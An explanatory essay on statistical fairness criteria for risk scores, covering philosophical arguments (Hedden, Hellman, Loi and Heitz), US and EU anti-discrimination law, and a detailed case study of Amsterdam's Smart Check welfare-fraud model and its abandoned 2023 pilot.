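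The predictor is wrong about 12 of the 40 people, but any other predictor would be wrong about more of them on average. Hedden checks it against eleven statistical criteria. It satisfies calibration within groups but fails the other ten, including balance, equal error rates, predictive parity and demographic parity. Yet it doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly because of their room, since it ignores rooms and relies on the one fact that matters. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

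The error rates differ because the coins in Room 2 are closer to even odds. The impossibility theorems do not force this result, since the base rates are equal. The Brier score is 0.156 in Room 1 and 0.24 in Room 2. A predictor could satisfy all eleven criteria by giving everyone a score of 0.5, but it would have to ignore the labels.

The argument has force because all the uncertainty in this example is irreducible. When scores differ from the true risks, unequal error rates may come from poor data or a careless model. Hedden accepts that they can then be evidence of unfairness, though they are not unfair in themselves.

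Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary for fairness. His example rules out the other criteria as requirements, but it does not prove that fairness requires calibration. The separate argument for requiring it is that, without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups.

If Hedden is right, an office can keep an accurate score and deal with injustice through other policies. Hedden compares this to a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour. The charge burdens poor drivers most, but the city can cut their income tax instead of complicating the charge. Likewise, a government could reform bail or pay reparations without altering the risk score. Hedden admits that such reforms may be politically impossible, and that the people who design a score seldom have the power to make them, so there may sometimes be good reason to modify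 or abandon even a fair predictor.

### Are people like coins?

An obvious objection is that a randomly assigned room, unlike race or sex, has no history of oppression and does not affect how a coin lands. Race and sex influence both what people do and what their records contain. Hedden agrees but answers that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary for fairness.

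That is correct, but someone could still hold that equal error rates are necessary only between groups that injustice has shaped. Neither version of Hedden's example tests this narrower claim. In the version with real people and real records, past injustice may have affected the records, but people are still assigned to rooms at random.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) point out in *People are not coins* that tossing a coin many times reveals its chance of landing heads, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to rely on what similar defendants did. They give the example of a car insurer choosing between two models. One sets a customer's premium from that customer's own driving, and the other from the records of many drivers, including people of the same age and sex. The second model seems to make a careful driver pay for other people's behaviour.

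Viganò and colleagues base their argument on a principle that several philosophers defend, that people should be treated as individuals. Stronger reasons can override this principle. For example, a doctor in an emergency may rely on statistics about a patient's group if that improves the patient's chance of survival. Viganò and colleagues infer that a score based on other people's data needs a justification, which will usually be its overall benefit. That justification might succeed only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, and equal error rates might be the right measure of proportion.

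The complaint still applies when all uncertainty is irreducible, because an office that uses even a perfect estimate of the true risk judges each person by what others with the same record did. But equalizing error rates is an odd remedy, since the office would still judge people by what others did and would usually take their group into account as well. Viganò and colleagues claim only that some such criterion could be necessary, and do not say which, so their argument weakens Hedden's conclusion but does not establish an alternative.

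The source of the numbers also matters less than Viganò and colleagues suggest. If each coin's label came from tossing a thousand identical coins, the predictor would still seem fair to both rooms. They accept that the distinction has no moral importance for coins, so their case depends entirely on the principle about people, which other philosophers reject. Frederick Schauer, for example, argues that even evidence about one individual relies on generalizations.

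### Who suffers the mistakes

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a measure of fairness based on error rates by distinguishing what to believe from how to act. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than making one pay damages. The evidence determines what the juror should believe, but the right verdict also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Calibration concerns belief, because it affects how far an office can trust a score. Hellman argues that fairness usually concerns how the office acts, so error rates are the more relevant measure.

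The measure Hellman proposes is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. English lawyers have long repeated William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied this maxim to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants would clearly be unfair, and a difference in the ratios might reveal it. The figures for groups A and B, and for Broward County after Barenstein's correction, are:

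| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Group B | 5.9% | 50% | 0.12 |
| Black defendants | 44.8% | 27.9% | 1.6 |
| White defendants | 23.5% | 48.8% | 0.48 |

The ratio is more than eight times as high in group A as in group B, although the office used the same threshold for both and so gave each kind of mistake the same weight in both groups. Hellman recognizes this problem, citing Corbett-Davies and Goel, and treats unequal ratios as a warning sign of unfairness, not proof of it.

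The warning gives an office two reasons to investigate. First, the data may be wrong. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a case about selling beer to young men, Justice Brennan suspected that police arrested reckless young men for drunk driving but escorted their female counterparts home. Second, accurate data may reflect an earlier injustice. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them harms them again because of it, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

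If the records are accurate and every score equals the true risk, the first reason disappears but the second remains. The second is really an objection to using certain facts against people, or to what happens to them afterwards, not an argument for equal error rates. A parole board that could predict perfectly would make no errors, but it would still keep people in prison for predicted crimes that abuse they had suffered made more likely. Hellman supports fellow legal scholar Sandra Mayson's suggestion that a high score should lead to help instead of detention where possible, which would make a false positive less harmful.

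Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Requiring equal error rates may push a lender to collect better data, but when no better data exist, the lender can only shift the burden from some applicants to others, as the office did between the blameless members of A and B.

The remaining claim is about how to share unavoidable harm among blameless people. Better prediction cannot settle it, because it concerns the errors that better prediction would still leave. The claim depends on treating people with the same outcome as alike, and someone who instead compares people with the same record will reject it.

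There is also disagreement about whose harm to count. Aziz Huq, a legal scholar, proposes weighing all the costs and benefits of crime control for a racial minority, including the benefit to victims, since much violent crime occurs within racial groups. Hellman objects that a benefit to some members of a group does not make up for unfairness to others. Suppose an exam gives these grades:

| | Women | Men |
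|---|---|---|
| Prepared, grade A | 60 | 16 |
| Prepared, grade C | 6 | 22 |
| Unprepared, grade A | 20 | 5 |
| Unprepared, grade C | 14 | 57 |

An A is about equally reliable for both sexes, since 75 per cent of the women who get one are prepared, as are 76 per cent of the men. But 91 per cent of prepared women get an A, compared with 42 per cent of prepared men. Men who never took the exam may benefit, because they face less competition for jobs from the prepared men who got a C. Hellman thinks this does not make the exam any fairer to those prepared men. That argument is persuasive about fairness to the people scored, but an office deciding whether to use a score at all still has reason to consider how it affects everyone else.

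### When calibration matters

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that fairness requires calibration in some settings but not in others. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which broadly means treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, when that treatment leaves the group worse off or comes from hostility or contempt.

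In their first case, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. An enjoyable film is worth 1 to each of them, a bad one costs 1, and watching nothing is worth 0. If the chance of enjoying a film is p, watching it is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Suppose a service gives users a score for the probability p that they will enjoy a film, and they gain 1 if they enjoy it and lose 1 if they don't. They should therefore watch whenever p is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. If the service gives Bob a score of 0.6 for a film that he has a 0.4 chance of enjoying, he watches it and loses 0.2 on average. If this happens to men generally, the service leaves them worse off than women, and Loi and Heitz call that discrimination.

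Equal error rates would not prevent the harm. Men and women might equally often choose films they should have skipped, but men might have about a 0.1 chance of enjoying those films and women about 0.4. The average loss would then be 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. This also counts against Hellman's claim that calibration mainly concerns belief, since a misleading score leads Bob to act against his own interests.

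In the second case, a judge decides which prisoners to release on parole. Loi and Heitz assume a harm of 1 for keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and a harm of 0 for every other decision. They use different thresholds for men and women to equalize the error rates, so the average harm among people who would not reoffend is the same for both sexes. The flags "high risk" and "low risk" mean different things for men and women, but on this account nobody suffers discrimination.

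The judge can still have a calibrated score underneath. Only the flag fails the test, so the case counts more against requiring predictive parity than against requiring calibrated scores. Loi and Heitz reply that the flag is what affects prisoners. The conclusion also changes with the people over whom one averages the harm, as they note. Applied to groups A and B, their account gives these results:

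| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, one threshold | 20% | 5.9% |
| Wrongly flagged per 100 members, one threshold | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate, equal error rates | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Wrongly flagged per 100 members, equal error rates | about 7 | about 9 |

If the office equalizes the error rates, blameless members of the two groups suffer the same average harm, but the average harm across all members is higher in B than in A. To equalize the harm per member, the office would have to give B a false positive rate about a quarter lower than A's. People who agree completely about what counts as harm can therefore still disagree about which criterion to use.

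Enough data can always correct miscalibration, even when the remaining uncertainty is irreducible, so the film service can give Bob calibrated scores however unpredictable his tastes are. But the parole judge will make some errors that no amount of data can prevent, and can spread them equally between men and women only by treating men and women with the same risk differently.

Choosing a criterion according to the harms in each setting fits these cases better than a universal rule does. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, by one of the researchers who proved the theorem about scores, argues that if an auditor treats failure on any plausible criterion as a warning, nearly every algorithm will trigger one, so no standard set of tests can serve as a minimum for all uses. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who generally favour a single threshold, also accept that some settings may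 justify different standards for different groups. For example, lending more to a poor group might improve the long-run distribution of wealth. But they deny that equal error rates are a good guide to when different standards are justified.

The view's weakness is that it leaves much to the judgment of whoever describes the harms. Loi and Heitz give no weight to prisoners' relatives and future victims in the parole case, and someone else could include them and reach a different answer.

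### Different thresholds under American law

American law has two main concepts of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, either on purpose or by using the trait explicitly. Disparate impact means that a rule burdens one group more than others without adequate justification, even though it does not mention the trait. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court found the rule illegal regardless of the company's intent, because a diploma had little to do with doing the job well.

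The rules on disparate impact come from particular statutes, mainly on employment and housing. The Constitution, which binds courts, police and other public bodies, restricts intentional discrimination and explicit classification. Suppose a court labelled white defendants high risk from a score of 6 and Black defendants from a score of 8. Hellman explains that this explicit racial classification would trigger strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for using race. Hellman expects such thresholds to fail that test. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

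Hellman argues that a developer may lawfully aim for more equal error rates, just as it may aim for predictive parity, because neither aim involves an intent to harm a group. But when scores are accurate and groups have different risks, an office can usually equalize error rates only by applying different rules to people with the same score. Hardt and colleagues' random adjustment also does this, so it would face much the same legal objection as separate thresholds.

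Calibration can also require information about groups. In one of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in one room has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and each coin in the other has a 0.3 chance. To be calibrated within each room, the scores must take into account which room a coin is in. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, therefore use separate tools for women and men.

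Hellman argues that a model may sometimes use race in a similar way, to decide which other facts are relevant. If unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, the model could count it only for white defendants and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Courts do not treat every use of racial categories as disparate treatment. The census may record race, for instance, but that differs greatly from using race to score a defendant. Hellman made the argument in 2020, and it probably became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

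Neither concept of discrimination specifies a statistical criterion. The best-known numerical test is the four-fifths rule in federal hiring guidelines, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Because it compares selection rates, it is a loose version of demographic parity. If the office offers a job to everyone it flags, it selects 50 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, a ratio of 0.4. Even perfect prediction would fail the rule, with a ratio of 0.64. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it is a crude test that often flags acceptable practices and misses doubtful ones.

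An employer whose selection rates differ between groups can defend a test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Under the 1991 Act, a worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative with less disparate impact. Reducible uncertainty therefore has some legal significance, because an employer who ignored information that would have improved the predictions and narrowed the gap is in a weaker position than one whose remaining errors were unavoidable.

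In April 2025 the president issued an executive order directing agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own claims under the 1991 Act. These changes do not reduce the legal risk of using separate thresholds, which may count as disparate treatment.

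### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination is the use of an apparently neutral rule that puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Other directives apply the same two concepts to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, though mostly in narrower areas. The Racial Equality Directive covers work, education, welfare, health care, and goods and services such as housing, but not criminal justice.

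A separate threshold for an ethnic group would normally be direct discrimination against whoever faced the stricter one, and a good purpose is not a general defence. The law permits positive action to make up for disadvantage, but the EU's Court of Justice has limited it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified women ahead of better-qualified men. A lower threshold for women on a hiring score looks much like that rule.

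The Court has also put equal treatment ahead of accurate group predictions. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums when statistics showed different risks. Since December 2012, insurers have had to set new premiums without regard to sex. If women and men with otherwise identical records have different risks, the premium will be too high for one sex and too low for the other. The law can therefore forbid insurers from using the information they would need to calibrate premiums within each group.

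For indirect discrimination, courts often compare the shares of each group that a rule excludes, but there is no fixed threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a British rule protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. About 77 per cent of men and 69 per cent of women met the condition in 1985, and the Court of Justice thought that this gap did not, on its face, look large enough to show indirect discrimination. The definition also allows a claimant to rely on false positive rates instead. If none of the remaining uncertainty can be reduced, an office can argue more easily that its rule is necessary, but it still has to show that its aim is important enough to justify the burden and that no less burdensome measure would achieve it.

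The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also names no fairness criterion, but it adds duties for developers and users of high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and, where appropriate, report how well the system works for particular groups. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the ban on direct discrimination still applies. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems.

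The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. In the meantime, the older equality directives apply. The Act's ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime has been in force since February 2025.

A developer could meet all of these duties with either a calibrated score and unequal error rates or a less informative score and more equal error rates, provided it could justify the result. The office that uses the system therefore chooses the criterion, as Amsterdam did when it built a model to select welfare applications for investigation.

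## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check, 2021 to 2023

With its Smart Check model, Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and resigned over the scandal in 2021.

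The project is unusually well documented because three news organizations investigated it together. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains.

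### The model and its label

A caseworker who finds an application suspicious can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the City of Amsterdam. Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a public register of algorithms, states that staff would check every flag and that a different employee would make the final decision about the benefit.

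The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type designed to let people see how it reaches a prediction. It used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that might stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether staff would judge a case "investigation-worthy", and it admitted that this judgment was open to interpretation. In *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam advised its developers to ask whether they trust the labels before comparing errors between groups, and to look for other methods if they do not. Smart Check's developers still compared errors between groups using these labels.

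### What the first model did

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged people | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |

The base rates follow from the table. People wrongly flagged make up 17.7 per cent of the non-Dutch group and 43.9 per cent of its members without the label. Members without the label are therefore 17.7/43.9, or about 40 per cent, of the group, so the base rate is about 60 per cent. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives 13.7/25.9, or 53 per cent, without the label and a base rate of 47 per cent.

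Base rates this high suggest that the figures come from the past investigations the city used to train and test the model, where more than half of the cases had the label. In the ordinary process, caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. This source is not certain, because the ratio of 17.7 to 13.7 also matches a result from the city's later test on recent applications.

The pattern resembles Broward County's. Among applicants without the label, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, yet a flag was slightly more reliable for non-Dutch applicants. The model was also weak. The figures imply that it was wrong about 42 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of Dutch ones, and that 52 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it did not flag had the label. Because the base rates were 13 points apart and the model made so many errors, the theorem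 about decisions implies that the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the reliability of a flag could not all be equal for the two groups.

### Why the city counted wrong flags per group

The city chose to equalize the share of all people in each group who are wrongly flagged, shown in the last row of the table. An investigation without cause harms the person investigated, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It decided against equalizing the share of flags that are wrong because it considered that measure too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

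As the City of Amsterdam's handbook notes, the measure also has a practical advantage because it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of each group. A false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged people who deserved no investigation, which an office that investigates only flagged people does not know.

The impossibility theorems do not stand in the way of this choice, because

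share of group wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

If an office flagged 30 per cent of each group and about a third of those flags were wrong in both, it would wrongly flag about 10 per cent of each group, whatever the base rates. This would meet the city's criterion. But with base rates of 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch ones, the false positive rates would be about 25 and 19 per cent. Blameless non-Dutch applicants would therefore be about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as blameless Dutch ones. When few people in either group deserve an investigation, the share of the group wrongly flagged and the false positive rate are almost the same.

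The criterion ignores misses, which fits poorly with the project's purpose. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay it. By that reasoning, a missed error also does harm, and the first model missed 41 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants with the label and 56 per cent of the Dutch ones.

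The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

### Reweighting the training data

The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few developers do, and found that, unlike the model, they wrongly flagged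 Dutch citizens and women more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 47 of 100 Western applicants have the label. The following weights would give both groups a base rate of 53.5 per cent:

| | Non-Western | Western |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a case with the label | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| Weight of a case without the label | 1.16 | 0.88 |

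These numbers are only an illustration, but the city's weights followed the same pattern. A model trained on such data is less likely to give a high score for a feature that is merely more common among non-Western applicants. It still does not use nationality, and the same threshold applies to everyone.

The lower scores for non-Western applicants are more accurate if the labels came from past investigators who judged that group too harshly. If the labels were accurate, the lower scores understate the group's risk.

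The correction met the city's own criterion, since Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged almost equally often. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged than women, because the city had corrected only for nationality. The gap in false positive rates also widened between full-time parents and other applicants, a comparison the city had not examined.

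### Does closing one gap always open another?

Lighthouse Reports compares these results to a game of whack-a-mole and claims that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. It states that, when base rates differ between groups, reducing the gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in the reliability of flags, the share flagged, or both.

The theorems show only that certain gaps cannot all be zero at once. One gap can still shrink without another growing. On the first model's figures, this would have happened if the city had cancelled a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, or if better information had halved the false positive and false negative rates in both groups.

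| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | A quarter of non-Dutch flags cancelled | Both error rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| Wrongly flagged, share of whole group | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| Share of unflagged people with the label | 11.9 | 15.2 | 5.8 |

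Cancelling flags contradicts the specific claim, because it cuts the gap in false positive rates by more than half and narrows the gap in the share flagged, while flags remain exactly as reliable as before. However, more non-Dutch applicants with the label go unflagged, and the last gap widens. Better information contradicts the general claim, because it shrinks all six gaps.

The investigators' statement is closer to the truth when an office cannot improve its predictions. By the accounting identity, rearranging the same errors cannot reduce the total of the gaps in error rates and outcome rates. Smart Check was wrong about two in five people in these data, so better information, if it existed, could have made it much more accurate.

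No theorem implies that a correction that helps migrants must hurt parents. Nobody had designed the model to protect parents, and methods exist that limit error gaps for several overlapping groups at once, usually with some loss of accuracy. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that a correction for migrants as a whole might leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

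### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot that, according to Lighthouse Reports, ran from June to August 2023. The gaps reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to be worth investigating than those flagged by caseworkers.

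The city had asked for one fairness criterion, and the model failed it in the pilot. An office can meet that criterion whatever the base rates are, so the conflict between fairness criteria does not explain the failure.

Poor calibration probably explains much of the rise in investigations. Suppose half of the training cases had the label and the scores were calibrated to those cases. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7 per cent of live applications deserve an investigation, and the features otherwise relate to the label as before, multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93 gives 0.096 to 1, or a chance of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy. But a higher threshold would not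 necessarily have changed which group received more wrong flags.

The shift from past investigations to ordinary applicants does not fully explain the reversal. The training data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, so a correction fitted to them might overshoot among applicants in general. But the applications from 2021 and 2022 also came from ordinary applicants, and the reweighted model had apparently looked fair on those. Either the applicants of 2023 were different or the earlier test was misleading. The test could have been misleading because investigators had rechecked only the applications that the first model flagged. If the city tested the reweighted model on the same files, it had only the caseworkers' original judgment of anyone flagged by the reweighted model but not by the first.

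Inconsistent labels could produce a reversal even if the model and the applicants stayed the same. Suppose the model flags 100 women and 100 men, and 60 of each deserve an investigation. If staff confirm all 60 of those men but only 50 of those women, they will record 40 wrong flags for men and 50 for women, which is 25 per cent more. The city's labels came from past investigations, then from a recheck without consequences, and then from live cases, so the labelling standard may well have changed.

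Chance may have contributed too. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the women and 9 per cent of the men, women would have been 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. The standard error of that two-point gap would be about 1.5 points, so it could easily arise by chance. With higher rates of wrong flags, the same ratio would be stronger evidence of a real difference.

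No one can separate these causes using only the totals the city released. Officials could not reproduce their original split of the data into training and test cases, and some of their results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted about another year to refine the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found an algorithm with such bias very difficult to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

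Caseworkers resumed the screening. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a choice, because the city's analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. According to the June 2025 Pulitzer Center article, Amsterdam had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.
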